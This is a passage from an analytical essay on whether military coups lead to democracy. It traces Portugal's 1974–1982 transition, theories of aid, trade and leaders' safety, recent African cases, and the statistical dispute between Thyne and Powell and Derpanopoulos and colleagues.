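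But radical units still dominated Lisbon. In November striking building workers besieged the assembly for more than thirty hours while the police and the army refused to intervene. On 20 November the cabinet announced that it could not govern and went on strike. Socialist leaders and moderate officers discussed moving the assembly to Porto. Politicians on both sides talked about militias, and a civil war between north and south was a real possibility.

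On 25 November paratroopers near Lisbon rebelled against their commanders. Rezola calls this an attempted coup by the radical military left. Palacios Cerezales thinks it was a revolt within the ranks that the moderates chose to treat as a coup, which would make it a mutiny in the terms used earlier. The moderates were prepared, and a commando regiment took control of Lisbon under a plan that Colonel António Ramalho Eanes directed. Some radicals wanted to respond with the naval infantry, and trade unionists asked friendly units for weapons. The radical officers hesitated but gave in, and the Communist leadership held back. A war could have followed if either had decided to fight.

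### The pacts and the Council of the Revolution

The officers who won on 25 November had defended the elected assembly, but they did not intend to leave politics. They offered to revise the April pact as long as its "essence" survived. Their first proposal gave the Council a part in choosing the prime minister, a veto over some laws, and the role of guarantor of the "democratic and socialist revolution". Francisco Sá Carneiro, the leader of the Popular Democrats, said this would be an "authentic military dictatorship with a liberalizing façade". Melo Antunes, who negotiated for the soldiers, admitted to his colleagues on the Council that the plan gave the military a very strong hold on political institutions.

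The two largest parties could threaten to leave the government, and they could now cite the votes they had won. The Council gave way on several points, and the two sides signed a new pact on 26 February 1976. The assembly passed the constitution on 2 April, with only the Christian Democrats voting against it. Castaño regards the constitution as largely a formal version of the pact.

| | Programme, April 1974 | First pact, April 1975 | Second pact and constitution, 1976 | Revision, 1982 |
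|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the president | The junta, until elections | Parliament and an assembly of soldiers | Voters | Voters |
| Council of the Revolution | Did not exist | Powers over president and government | Rules on whether laws are constitutional; makes law for the armed forces | Abolished |
| The Movement's assembly | No role | Helps to elect the president | Abolished | None |

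The Council could strike down laws that an elected parliament had passed. It also had the sole right to legislate on the organisation and discipline of the armed forces. This was substantive entrenchment in Varol's sense, and the constitution protected it from amendment for four years.

The parties also made a bargain over the presidency. The president would chair the Council, whose members were all soldiers, so a civilian candidate faced serious obstacles. The Socialists, the Popular Democrats and the Christian Democrats all backed Eanes, who won 61.6 percent of the vote in June 1976. Otelo de Carvalho, running for the far left, won 16.5 percent.

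Eanes was now president, chief of the general staff and chairman of the Council. He used these posts to limit the Council's power, though he could have used them to rule. He made its members choose between their seats and their regional commands, so that none of them could both make policy and command troops. He also restored the ordinary chain of command and put officers he trusted into key positions. Some councillors wanted to place the Council at the top of the armed forces instead. Castaño describes them as ending up in "a sort of gilded cage", with large formal powers, few of which they could use.

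The last danger came from a conservative alliance that won the 1979 election and wanted to change the constitution by referendum, bypassing the two-thirds majority the constitution required. The alliance put up its own general against Eanes in the presidential election of December 1980. The Socialists backed Eanes on condition that he rule out the referendum and, if he won, give up command of the armed forces. He won with 56 percent of the vote and gave up the command early in 1981.

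The conservatives then needed Socialist votes to pass the revision, and both groups wanted to abolish the Council. The Communists and several members of the Council urged Eanes to dissolve parliament before it could finish. Eanes disliked the parts of the revision that reduced his own powers, but he refused. Parliament approved the revision on 12 August 1982 by 195 votes out of 250, and in September he signed the law that abolished the Council.

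### Why it ended in democracy

The officers' intentions explain some of this. Leite Pinto argues that without the programme Portugal would not have the constitutional democracy it has now. In every later quarrel, the parties could use the programme to accuse the soldiers of breaking their own promise. But the Movement that wrote it also approved the July 1975 plan to bypass the assembly. Good intentions in April 1974 can explain why an election was scheduled, but the soldiers changed their minds too often for those intentions to explain the outcome.

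Palacios Cerezales gives the main credit to the hundreds of thousands of people who voted and then demonstrated in 1975. His best evidence is that garrison officers who had watched the revolution from a distance refused to shoot at crowds, which broke the radicals' chain of command. He also shows that crowd size alone did not decide the outcome, since the radicals filled squares too, especially in Lisbon and the south. Left-wing crowds had beaten Spínola in September 1974, but ten months later the same tactics failed against the Socialists, who by then had won an election. The demonstrations against the radicals seem to have worked because they reinforced an election result that nobody could seriously dispute.

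The election therefore mattered more than its immediate effects suggest. Castaño reports the historian Kenneth Maxwell's view that the radical officers came to regret allowing it, because any result would create a rival source of legitimacy. The parties then used the result as leverage, first against Gonçalves and later against the moderates.

In *As Forças Armadas e a Democracia Portuguesa, 1974-1982*, Rato (2000) argues that the revolutionary phase ended because part of the armed forces acted in close alliance with the democratic parties. This is hard to deny, since neither votes nor rallies could have disarmed the radical units in Lisbon. But the November victory explains only why the radicals lost, not why the winners eventually gave up power. The winners' first proposals for the second pact show that they might have taken on a permanent role as guardians. The parties' resistance and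 Eanes's choices did more to prevent that than the November victory did.

*Revolutionary versus reactionary*, a comparison of Portugal and Spain, argues that failed coups helped tighten civilian control in both countries. The events of November 1975 fit this account if they were a coup attempt, because they allowed Eanes to purge the radicals. The failed coup of March 1975 at first had the opposite effect, because it put the Council of the Revolution at the head of the state.

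Foreign governments also helped. Willy Brandt, François Mitterrand and James Callaghan supported the Socialist leader, Mário Soares, through the network of European socialist parties. European governments and the United States attached conditions to financial aid, and an American aircraft carrier anchored off the presidential palace in February 1975. Revista IDEES lists these pressures but concludes that domestic causes mattered most. The sequence of events supports this conclusion, since the carrier's presence did not prevent the Movement's sharpest turn to the left a month later, and the soldiers who refused to fire in the north were responding to the crowd facing them. Foreign money and contacts strengthened the moderate parties but did not decide which side the garrisons took.

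### How well Portugal fits the idea of a democratic coup

Portugal meets Varol's broad test because soldiers overthrew a dictatorship, held free elections and passed power to the winners. It fits his detailed attributes less closely, since they describe a military that responds to popular opposition after the leader has refused to go. Many Portuguese opposed Caetano, and students had protested against the regime, but no mass movement was demanding his resignation in April 1974. The crowds came out once the coup was under way. The preamble in Constitute Project's *Portugal 1976 (rev. 2005)* credits the Movement with having "reflected the deepest feelings of the Portuguese people". That may well be true, but the officers had to guess at those feelings when they acted.

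About 400 officers, mostly captains and majors, carried out the coup. They acted against their own high command and then purged it. Roth criticizes Varol for treating the military as a single agent, and that criticism applies especially to Portugal, because the democratic outcome there depended on one part of the army defeating another.

The handover was also slow. The Portuguese elected an assembly after one year and a parliament after two, but soldiers kept political powers under constitutional law for more than eight. Political scientists disagree about when the transition ended. Those who look mainly at elections say 1976, and those who think an unelected military council is incompatible with democracy say 1982. Some date the consolidation of democracy to 1986, when voters chose a civilian president, or even to 1989. Varol's framework allows for entrenchment, so the delay does not disqualify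 the case. But "democratic coup" is a generous description of the whole process, since soldiers stayed in politics for most of a decade after the one-day coup.

Portugal shows that a coup can lead to democracy, but a single case can't show how often this happens, and Portugal's route may have been rare. Castaño cites Gretchen Casper's study of 24 transitions between 1974 and 1993, in which Portugal was one of only two countries to reach a consolidated democracy through what Casper called extreme conflict.

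No one could have reliably predicted that the coup would lead to democracy. On 26 April 1974, an observer had only the officers' promise of elections as evidence. By March 1975, most of the officers at the Armed Forces Movement's assembly wanted to break that promise. In July 1975, after the election, the losers were still governing. Even after 25 November, the officers who had prevailed that day were asking for powers that the leader of the second-largest party considered a disguised dictatorship. There was strong reason to expect democracy only after Eanes had begun to dismantle the military's political power, more than two years after the coup.

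## Why soldiers who seize power might give it up

In Portugal, voters, party leaders and rival officers pushed the soldiers out of politics over eight years. Political scientists have looked for more general reasons why a junta might give up power, even if it never meant to. Foreign donors may insist on elections, and traders and investors may lose confidence in a military government. Coup leaders may also decide that an election is safer for them than holding on to power. An observer can look for most of these pressures on the day of a coup, but must wait to see whether the free elections and handover on Varol's list take place.

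### Aid in return for elections

During the Cold War, a coup leader who displeased Western donors could hope for Soviet money. That money disappeared in the early 1990s. The European Union, and later the United States, then began to demand that any government that took power in a coup schedule elections quickly or lose its aid. In *A coup for democracy?*, Goemans (2014) argues that coup leaders in aid-dependent countries had to comply, because without foreign money they could not pay the troops or keep the economy going. His post summarises *Coups and Democracy* (2013), an article he wrote with Nikolay Marinov.

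Niger was an extreme case. When Major Daouda Malam Wanké took power there in 1999, aid covered about 80 percent of the government's operating budget. He assured the European Union that he would hold elections soon and asked it for money. Tandja won those elections.

*Putsch for Democracy* (Goemans and Marinov 2008), an early draft of the article, treats a coup as two decisions. A plotter first decides whether to try to seize power. If he succeeds, he decides whether to keep it or call an election.

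A plotter who tries to keep power succeeds with probability β. Success is worth 1 to him and failure is worth 0, so trying is worth β on average. If he calls an election instead, he gets the policy the median voter wants, which is worth *t*<sub>m</sub> to him. The median voter is the person in the middle of the range of opinion, whose preferred policy should win a fair election because no rival policy can get a majority against it. The plotter therefore tries to keep power if β is at least *t*<sub>m</sub>, and otherwise calls an election.

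The coup itself succeeds with probability α, and a failed coup is worth 0 to him. Leaving the ruler in place is worth *t*<sub>sq</sub> (for "status quo"). So he attempts the coup only if

α × (the larger of β and *t*<sub>m</sub>) ≥ *t*<sub>sq</sub>.

Foreign pressure lowers β, because a junta without money is less likely to survive. Some coup leaders who would otherwise have kept power therefore call elections. Seizing power also becomes less valuable, so some plotters never attempt a coup.

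Suppose policy runs along a line from 0 to 10. The ruler is at 9 and the median voter at 5. A moderate plotter is at 6 and a hardline plotter at 8. A policy at a plotter's own position is worth 1 to him, and each point of distance from it lowers that value by 0.1.

| | Moderate plotter (at 6) | Hardline plotter (at 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of leaving the ruler in place | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Value of ruling himself | 1.0 | 1.0 |
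| Value of a fair election | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Chance of success he needs if he can be sure of keeping power | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of success he needs if a fair election must follow | 78% | He never acts |

If the hardliner and the moderate can both be sure of keeping power, either may stage a coup when the odds of success are good enough. If a fair election must follow, the hardliner prefers the current ruler, because a coup would leave policy three points from his position instead of one. The moderate still gains from a successful coup, but he now needs better odds to attempt it. The dividing line between those who would gain and those who would lose is 7, halfway between the ruler and the median voter. The election requirement should therefore reduce the number of coups and leave mainly those that move a country towards what its voters want.

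If the ruler is also at 5, as a fairly elected government might be, nobody gains from a coup that leads to a fair election. In theory, the requirement therefore protects representative governments from coups but not unrepresentative ones. This is close to the effect Collier wanted from his guidance system, and it does not depend on foreign governments judging the ruler correctly.

Real attempts succeed only about half the time, well below every threshold in the table. Real plotters must therefore dislike the ruler more than these two do, overrate their chances, or want office for its own sake. The last possibility matters most, because a plotter who wants to be president gains nothing from an election that makes someone else president. Dahl and Gleditsch read the argument as implying that only people who expect to win the election will stage a coup. In Goemans's version, however, the moderate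 plotter does not have to win or even stand, as long as he prefers the likely winner to the ruler.

### What the aid evidence shows

The draft covers 202 successful coups between 1960 and 2004. Goemans and Marinov count an election as competitive only if it allows opposition candidates and several parties and the real ruler's office is at stake. Only 20 percent of coups before 1991 led to such an election within five years, compared with 68 percent of later coups. The draft's totals imply that the 68 percent figure is based on fewer than 20 coups.

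To test whether aid was the reason, Goemans and Marinov looked at how likely a country was to hold an election in each year after a coup. Before 1991, dependence on Western aid made no detectable difference. Between 1991 and 2001, extra aid worth 10 percent of national income was associated with roughly 40 percent higher odds of an election that year. Former French colonies had more than twice the odds of other countries. Goemans and Marinov tentatively attribute this to economic pressure from Paris and the fear of French troops.

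They also looked for signs that donors' insistence on elections deterred coups. Someone who seized power in 1985 could not have foreseen this requirement, so it cannot have deterred him. If it did deter later plotters, leaders who took power before 1991 should have been slower to call elections in the 1990s than leaders who took power after the rules changed. They were slower, and their odds of calling elections in any given year were about a third as high. But this difference is not statistically significant after controlling for how long each leader had already ruled.

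Another explanation for the pattern is that people in poor countries had tired of dictators by the 1990s. Goemans and Marinov reply that this would distort their result only if opinion changed most where aid was greatest, and they see no reason to expect that. Reverse causation is harder to dismiss. A junta's promise of elections may attract more aid, which would produce the same correlation.

The later elections also changed less. Before 1991, the coup's leader was out of power after 79 percent of post-coup elections, and the country's Polity score rose by an average of 3.7 points. After 1991, the figures were 65 percent and 2.0 points. International observers judged about 80 percent of the later elections they monitored to be substantially free, but Goemans and Marinov estimate that only about half of all post-coup elections amounted to a transition to democracy. Donor pressure probably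 did lead to elections under leaders who would otherwise have held none, and these leaders had the strongest motive to control the result.

### Trade and investor confidence

Donors have the most power over very poor countries. Chacha and Powell (2017), in *Economic interdependence and post-coup democratization*, argue that soldiers in more developed economies may give up power without any threat from outside. After a coup, investors and trading partners doubt that courts will enforce contracts or the government will respect property. Côte d'Ivoire had long been stable before its 1999 coup, and its income per head fell from $1,847 in 1998 to $1,531 in 2000. The more an economy depends on trade and contracts, the more it has to lose from such doubts, and the less soldiers know about running it. A quick election shows investors and trading partners that "rule by the gun" is temporary.

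Chacha and Powell's abstract refers to more than 200 coups between 1950 and 2010, but their main test covers the 147 successful coups against authoritarian governments for which they had trade data. Only 27 of these, or 18 percent, were followed by democracy in the third year after the coup. Their classification is strict because it requires that power has changed hands at least once. The three-year wait also means that countries like Mauritania don't count as democracies. Officers took power there in 2005 and handed over to an elected president in 2007, but the presidential guard overthrew him in 2008 after he had dismissed several senior officers.

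They then compared countries at the 20th percentile on several economic measures with countries at the 80th. They controlled for income per head, the length of authoritarian rule, whether the old ruler was a soldier, how many democracies were nearby, and the Cold War.

| Measure | Coups | Chance of democracy, low score | Chance of democracy, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total trade | 147 | 9% | 45% |
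| Willingness to keep money in banks | 130 | 12% | 29% |
| Use of life insurance contracts | 104 | 7% | Over 90% |
| Range and complexity of products | 60 | 9% | 43% |

Private investment had no reliable effect in the main models. Income per head had none either, so the results do not simply show that richer countries democratize.

The life insurance result is implausibly strong. If it were right, that measure alone would separate the democracies from the dictatorships almost perfectly, but the whole model does much worse. The trade result rests on more cases, but some of the effect may come from the size of the country. Chacha and Powell write of "trade dependence", yet they measure the total value of a country's imports and exports, not trade as a share of its economy. A big country will usually trade more than a small one even if it depends on trade less.

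The examples they cite, the economic damage after the coups in Thailand in 2014 and Egypt in 2013, also raise doubts about the mechanism. In Thailand, factory output and consumer confidence fell and money left the stock market, but the generals stayed in government for years. Egypt's army runs businesses from farming to tourism, so it had more reason than most armies to care about investors, but it did not leave either. In Chile, income per head fell from about $6,500 in 1972 to about $4,800 in 1975, after the 1973 coup, and General Pinochet ruled until 1990. A coup can badly damage an economy without persuading the officers to leave, especially if they can make everyone else bear the losses.

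Chacha and Powell present their argument partly as an alternative to Marinov and Goemans, who found their effect in poor countries that depend on aid. The two results are compatible, because Marinov and Goemans look at whether an election takes place, while Chacha and Powell look at whether democracy is still in place three years after the coup. Donors may be able to get a poor country to hold an election without being able to make democracy last.

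### Legitimacy and personal safety

A coup leader also has self-interested reasons to want an election. Because he took power by force, he has no better claim to it than any other officer. Winning an election would let him claim popular consent, which his military rivals cannot. Dahl and Gleditsch report that coup leaders often lose power quickly, with fewer than 70 percent still in power after one year, fewer than half after two and fewer than a quarter after six. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis, finds that they stay in power for a much shorter time than leaders who come to office normally and then illegally extend their terms.

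How a ruler leaves office also affects what happens to him afterwards. The political scientist Michael Miller makes this point in his book *Shock to the System* (2021). According to his figures, cited by Dahl and Gleditsch, only 2 percent of leaders who leave office by regular means are imprisoned or killed within the following year, compared with 36.6 percent of those who lose power irregularly. Miller therefore describes democratic reform as "a salvation rather than sacrifice" for a ruler in danger.

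Dahl and Gleditsch cite a second set of figures from the book. A year after losing office, 31.5 percent of leaders were in exile, 13.9 percent were in jail and 12.5 percent were dead. These figures appear in a passage about coups, but Dahl and Gleditsch do not specify which leaders are included. The group may well include leaders who left by both regular and irregular means, since the combined share in jail or dead, 26.4 percent, lies between the two earlier rates.

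The gap between 2 and 36.6 percent overstates what a junta leader can gain by holding an election. Many leaders who leave office by regular means are ordinary politicians whom nobody wanted to jail. A general who has imprisoned or killed opponents may face trial even if he leaves by regular means. An election is safer for him only if he trusts the winner not to punish him.

This explains why officers bargain before they leave power. In Niger in 2010, according to Goemans, General Salou Djibo secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters before he held elections. Egypt's generals also obtained immunity from prosecution. On this account, the privileges that Varol calls entrenchment are part of the reason soldiers leave, and a transition that denied them any protection might never begin. If civilians later revoke that protection, the next junta has less reason to trust such an offer.

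Miller's argument also makes the officers' intentions less important. In a 2021 podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Michael Miller on the Unexpected Paths to Democratization*, he said that many transitions begin with violent elite struggles in which people are "barely even thinking about" democracy. He examined 139 democratic transitions between 1800 and 2014, according to a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) note on his book. Some followed a shock such as a coup, a civil war or a defeat abroad. In others, the regime had allowed elections without meaning to democratize.

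But fear can also make a leader more repressive. Dahl and Gleditsch point out that a leader who expects another coup may purge the army, buy off the officers who could replace him and jail the opposition. A strong leader may have little to fear. An officer who has brought down an entire regime has shown potential rivals how strong he is, so he may feel safer than one who only pushed aside a colleague. Varol argues that coups against entire regimes are the ones that open the way to democracy, but their leaders may have the least need to hold an election.

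### Controlled elections and foreign sponsors

A coup leader can meet each of these pressures by holding a rigged election. In *Contrary to recent reports, coups are not a catalyst for democracy*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, Oisín Tansey, a specialist in international relations at King's College London, accepts that coup leaders have held elections more often since the Cold War. But he argues that rulers often use elections as "window dressing" and rig the system so that they cannot lose. In Cambodia, Hun Sen led a coup in 1997, won an election the following year and remained prime minister until 2023.

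Tansey notes that after coups since 1991, the average country's score on the 21-point Polity scale rose by less than one point over the next five years. That is a poor record, but the average includes coups against elected governments, which usually lower the score, so it is little help in judging coups against dictators. An average near zero could also result from large gains in some countries and large losses in others.

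A controlled election also removes the deterrent to a coup. The hardline plotter in the example did not attempt one because a fair election would have moved policy away from what he wanted. If he can decide who wins, he can have both the aid and the presidency, and a coup is as attractive to him as it was during the Cold War.

Tansey also objects that foreign governments apply pressure unevenly. Some do not care about democracy, and those that do often tolerate a coup when the country is an ally or strategically important. A junta with a rich enough sponsor can ignore pressure from other governments, as Egypt's generals could after 2013, when Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states offered them $12 billion.

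International rules on coups have also changed, in ways that do not always favour democracy. In *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm*, Tansey describes standards that developed from the early 1990s, under which outsiders should help return ousted leaders to power and keep coup leaders out of future politics. He finds that governments have only partly lived up to them. Both rules make sense when the ousted leader was elected, but returning a dictator to power would end any chance of a transition. The ban on coup leaders is more useful in such cases, because it stops them from running in elections they control. But it also gives an ambitious officer one less reason to hold an election.

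### When outsiders condemn a coup

Thyne and Hitch (2020), in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, argue that coup leaders are more likely to move toward democracy when democratic states support them than when outsiders condemn them. Leaders with that support have a reason to hold elections, since they want to keep it and build legitimacy at home. Condemned leaders have no such support to protect and are more likely to turn to authoritarian rule to survive. Thyne and Hitch compared countries' paths after coups with the reactions of foreign states and international organisations, and concluded that outside actors play key roles in determining how democratic a government becomes after a coup.

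This is compatible with Goemans's account, although the two seem to conflict. A threat to withhold aid works only if the junta expects to receive the aid if it holds elections. If donors have cut off a coup leader and he expects no aid whatever he does, the threat no longer gives him a reason to hold them. If both accounts are right, the best policy would be to make aid conditional on terms he can still meet.

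The causation may partly run the other way, however. Democratic governments are more likely to support a coup whose leaders already look ready to hold elections. Mauritania's junta, for example, promptly announced elections in 2005. A foreign ministry that welcomed the announcement would have been responding to a transition that was already likely, and might have contributed little to it.

Thyne and Hitch's opening example also shows how hard the policy is to apply. After Egypt's 2013 coup, Senators John McCain and Lindsey Graham wanted to stop American aid. Eliot Engel, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, feared that Egypt's generals would then ask, "Well, why do we have to listen to you?" President Obama avoided the word "coup" and continued the aid, and Egypt did not return to democracy. Support without a firm condition gave the generals no reason to hold a fair election,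 and money from Gulf states might have weakened any condition Obama set.

Foreign pressure also works better when coup leaders can predict it. American law restricts aid after certain coups, but officials can avoid the restriction by not calling an event a coup. Thyne and Hitch complain that coup leaders have to guess how foreign governments will apply their own rules. This uncertainty weakens deterrence most, because plotters need to know the penalty before they act.

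### Penalties for coups in 2025 and 2026

Little of the evidence for these mechanisms is recent. Goemans and Marinov ended their analysis of aid in 2001, partly to leave out the effects of the September 11 attacks and of China's growing presence in poor countries. Chacha and Powell's data on coups end in 2010. Neither study can show how much foreign pressure coup leaders feel now. Several developments suggest that this pressure has weakened, at least in parts of Africa.

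One reason soldiers might give up power is to keep Western aid. The United States closed USAID, its main foreign aid agency, in July 2025. Other donors and American programmes remain, but a threat to cut off aid is less effective against countries that receive less of it.

Regional organisations have also lost some of their influence over coup leaders. *Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) found that foreign reactions strongly affect how long coup leaders stay in power, and found tentative evidence that international organisations have mattered more than individual states since the Cold War. In January 2025 the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger took their countries out of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, which had imposed sanctions on all three after coups. They have formed their own alliance and turned to Russia for military help. Russia's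 support resembles the Soviet support that ended in the early 1990s, but it is smaller and consists more of soldiers and weapons than of money to run a government.

The African Union still suspends members after coups, but suspension does not always lead soldiers to hand over power. In July 2026 the chair of its Commission, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, travelled to Mali, nearly six years after the August 2020 coup. Afriquinfos' *Dialogue UA-Mali* (2026) describes him as determined to return the country to legality through diplomacy.

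The African Union has also accepted an outcome its own rules forbid. Its charter on democracy bars coup leaders from standing in the elections meant to restore constitutional order. General Brice Oligui Nguema, who had taken power in Gabon in 2023, ran for president in April 2025 and won with about 95 percent of the vote. The African Union lifted Gabon's suspension the same month.

Coups have become more common too. Africa had eleven between 2020 and 2025, according to the Journal of Democracy. Marinov and Goemans attributed the fall in coups after 1991 partly to foreign pressure, so their theory would predict a rise if that pressure had weakened. But insurgencies and economic hardship could also explain the rise, and nobody has yet separated these causes. Gabon is more direct evidence, because it concerns what a plotter can expect after he succeeds. An officer who watched it could reasonably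 conclude that a coup leader can run in the election that outsiders demand, win it overwhelmingly and have his country readmitted within weeks.

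## Do coups raise the chance of democracy? The statistical dispute

If donors, investors and personal danger push juntas towards elections, the effect should appear in the record of past coups. Two teams of political scientists tested this on largely the same list of coups and reached opposite conclusions. Thyne and Powell, who compiled the list, concluded in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy* (2016) that coups promote democratization. George Derpanopoulos, Erica Frantz, Barbara Geddes and Joseph Wright replied in 2016 that coups mostly replace one dictatorship with another. The teams differ over what counts as democratization and, more importantly, over which dictatorships to compare.

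### What followed past coups

Derpanopoulos and his co-authors summarised their study for Good Authority, a political science site. They left out coups against elected governments because democracies that fall to a coup often recover quickly, and counting those recoveries would make coups look good for democracy. They sorted the remaining successful coups by what came next.

| What followed a successful coup against a dictatorship | 1950–1989 | 1990–2015 |
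|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 12% | 40% |
| A new autocracy | 56% | 50% |
| The same regime under a new leader | 32% | 10% |

The study also found that 14 percent of coups in the first period and 40 percent in the second were followed by democracy within two years. By either measure, the share roughly tripled. Most of the increase came from a fall in the share of coups that only changed the leader, while the share that produced a new autocracy hardly changed.

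The percentages for the later period are based on very few coups. Nearly half of all dictatorships had at least one coup between 1950 and 1989, but only 12 percent have had one since. Another part of the same study counts 49 attempts against dictatorships between 1990 and 2014, of which 19 succeeded. The ten-point gap between new autocracies and democracies in the later period therefore amounts to about two coups. That part of the study also lists seven coups that led to democracy, seven that led to a new autocracy and five that only changed the leader, which does not match the table. New autocracies were clearly the more common result during the Cold War, but their lead since then has been so small that reclassifying a few cases could remove it.

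The table covers only successful coups, so it overstates the chance that an attempt will lead to democracy. After the Cold War, 63 percent of attempts failed. Over the whole period, only 6 percent of failed coups led to democracy and 3 percent to a new dictatorship. Combining these figures, an attempt since 1990 had roughly a 19 percent chance of leading to democracy and a 20 percent chance of leading to a new dictatorship. In the remaining 60 percent or so of cases, the regime survived.

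A different measure gives less favorable results. In *Good coup, bad coup*, a post on the Predictive Heuristics blog, Andreas Beger looked at all 227 successful coups on Powell and Thyne's original list and compared each country's broad Polity category a week before the coup with its category two years later. The country had become more democratic in 18 percent of cases, had not changed in about 41 percent, and had become less democratic in 40 percent. These figures include coups against elected governments, which usually start out more democratic and so can decline further, so they understate how well coups against dictators turned out. Beger was surprised to find that more than a third of coups in sub-Saharan Africa since 1990 were followed by a more liberal regime.

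### Why a rate is not an effect

None of these rates shows whether a coup made democracy more likely. A 40 percent rate after coups would be a fourfold increase if only 10 percent of similar dictatorships became democracies without a coup over the same period, but no increase if 40 percent did.

To estimate the effect of coups, researchers need to compare similar dictatorships, which are hard to find. Geddes's earlier research showed that military dictatorships have more coups than other dictatorships and are also more likely to democratize. A simple comparison of countries with and without coups would therefore show more democracy after coups even if the coups had no effect. Regimes close to collapse may also be more likely both to have coups and to democratize, but researchers have no good yearly measure of how close a regime is to collapse, so they can't adjust for it as well as they can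 for military rule.

Miller reports in *Research Interests*, a summary of his own work, that more than nine in ten democratic transitions since 1800 followed either a violent shock, such as a coup, or elections held by an established ruling party. We can learn a good deal from this about how democracies begin, but little about how often coups lead to democracy, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose 100 coups produce 14 democracies and only six other dictatorships democratize. Then 70 percent of the new democracies began with a coup, although 86 percent of the coups did not lead to democracy.

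### Thyne and Powell's estimate

Most earlier research treated coups as a danger to democracies. Thyne and Powell pointed out that the vast majority of coups happen in dictatorships, and they studied authoritarian regimes between 1950 and 2008. They expected successful coups to promote democracy because the new leader needs legitimacy and economic growth. They expected failed coups to promote it too, because an attempt warns the ruler that he must reform to stay in power.

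For each year, Thyne and Powell checked whether the country had had a coup within a three-year window and whether its Polity score had risen to 6 or more. *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* (Powell, Smith and Chacha 2019) restates their main result that a failed coup roughly doubled the chance that a dictatorship would democratize in a given year, and that successful coups had a nearly identical effect. The result held when Thyne and Powell varied the model and added control variables. The effect was stronger in the most autocratic countries and under long-serving rulers, where democratization was otherwise least likely.

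According to Powell and colleagues, the original argument included the concession that bad outcomes were far more likely than good ones and that democratization remained rare even after a coup. Derpanopoulos and his co-authors reran the model and objected that the estimated effect of a coup after the Cold War was only 1.2 percent. They presumably mean 1.2 percentage points a year. If 2 in 100 dictatorships democratize in an ordinary year, an extra 1.2 is a 60 percent increase, so "roughly double" and "quite small" may describe effects of about the same size.

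The choice of outcome matters more. A country whose score rises from 5 to 6 counts as a democratization, while one whose score falls from 5 to −9 counts the same as one where nothing happened. Predictive Heuristics offers this as a likely reason why Thyne and Powell found a benefit although most coups left countries either no better off or worse off. Beger did not test the explanation, but the logic is sound. If coups cause large changes in either direction, more countries will cross the democratic threshold. A study that counts only those crossings can estimate their likelihood correctly and still miss the risk that a coup will make a country less democratic.

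The threshold also affects how many transitions there are to explain. Under the Polity rule, 13 transitions worldwide took place within three years of a failed coup. Powell and colleagues count 23 using another well-known classification of democracies.

Their article also identifies a problem with timing. A dataset records the year in which a transition is complete, but the decision to democratize may come years earlier. A coup late in the process can then appear to have caused a transition that was already under way. Portugal's transition, for example, is dated 1976, so the coup of April 1974 and the failed one of 25 November 1975 both fall within the window and count as coups followed by democracy. Yet by November 1975 the country had already elected its constituent assembly. Six of the 13 transitions after failed coups also have a successful coup in the same window. After reviewing the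 African cases one by one, Powell dropped the claim that failed coups generally promote democracy.

### The reply

Derpanopoulos and his co-authors used a yes-or-no measure of democracy. They counted a transition only when power changed hands through a free and fair election, because scales such as Polity also register cosmetic reforms. Their example is Zaire, where Mobutu legalized opposition parties in 1990 and stayed in power.

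They studied 285 dictatorships between 1950 and 2015. For each year, they estimated each dictatorship's chance of becoming a democracy and, separately, its chance of being replaced by another autocracy. They recorded whether a successful coup had taken place that year or in the previous two years. They controlled for how long the regime and its leader had been in power and for anything that affected all countries in the same year, such as the end of the Cold War.

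They found no correlation between successful coups and democratization during the Cold War, and a positive but statistically insignificant one afterward. With so few coups, the data cannot distinguish a real effect from chance, so the later result is only weak evidence that the true effect is zero.

The estimates for adverse regime change, the replacement of one autocracy by another, were large and significant. The study reports that a recent coup raised the chance by 19 percent during the Cold War and by 27 percent afterwards. These are almost certainly percentage points, because the model predicts the probability itself. The low ordinary risk also supports this reading. The classification records 114 such changes since 1950, and Dahl and Gleditsch have about 4,100 yearly observations of non-democratic countries, so the risk in a typical year is around 3 percent. A relative increase of 19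 percent would raise it only to about 3.3 percent, which a study of this size could hardly detect.

Some of this large effect follows from the definitions, because coups are one of the main ways one autocracy replaces another. When Idi Amin overthrew Obote in 1971, for example, the coup and the change of regime were the same event. For a coup to lead to democracy, someone must also hold an election.

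The way the data divide up a transition sharpens the contrast. After the 2010 coup in Niger, soldiers governed for about a year before handing over to an elected president. The classification treats Tandja's last months as one autocratic regime, the junta as another, and the elected government as a democracy. The yearly model therefore appears to count the coup as an adverse regime change in 2010, followed by a separate democratization in 2011. Yet the same authors cite Niger as a coup that brought democracy. What Varol calls a democratic coup, in which the army removes a dictator, governs for a while and then leaves, at first looks the same in the data as the founding of a new dictatorship. The 27-point figure therefore shows that coups often bring new unelected rulers to power, but not how many of those rulers meant to stay.

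Derpanopoulos and his co-authors also tested Thyne and Powell's own model. The democratizing effect disappeared once they controlled for whether soldiers ran the regime. This is a serious objection when soldiers were already in power before the coup, as in Nigeria in 1975, because military regimes have both more coups and more transitions. It is less convincing when a coup against a civilian dictator puts soldiers in power. Military rule is then a result of the coup, and perhaps the way the coup leads to an election. Controlling for it would remove part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

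### Comparing countries or comparing regimes

Thyne and Powell's result also disappeared when Derpanopoulos and his co-authors used fixed effects, a method that compares a unit only with itself over time. This second change led to a separate dispute. Many of the unmeasurable differences between Egypt and Haiti stay the same from year to year, so comparing Egypt with its own past removes them.

In its simplest form, without control variables, the model is

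*D*<sub>it</sub> = *α*<sub>i</sub> + *β* × *C*<sub>it</sub> + error.

Here *i* stands for the unit and *t* for the year. *D* is 1 if a dictatorship becomes a democracy that year and 0 otherwise. *C* is 1 if there was a coup in that year or the two years before. *α*<sub>i</sub> is each unit's own baseline chance of democratizing, and *β* is the change in that chance after a recent coup. The method estimates *β* only from how far *C* in a given year departs from the unit's own average, so a unit in which *C* never changes contributes nothing to the estimate.

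The unit of analysis can be a whole country or a regime-case, which is an unbroken period of rule by one autocratic regime. In a hypothetical country, regime A rules for four years without a coup. At the start of the fifth year, a coup replaces it with regime B, which holds a free election at the end of that year.

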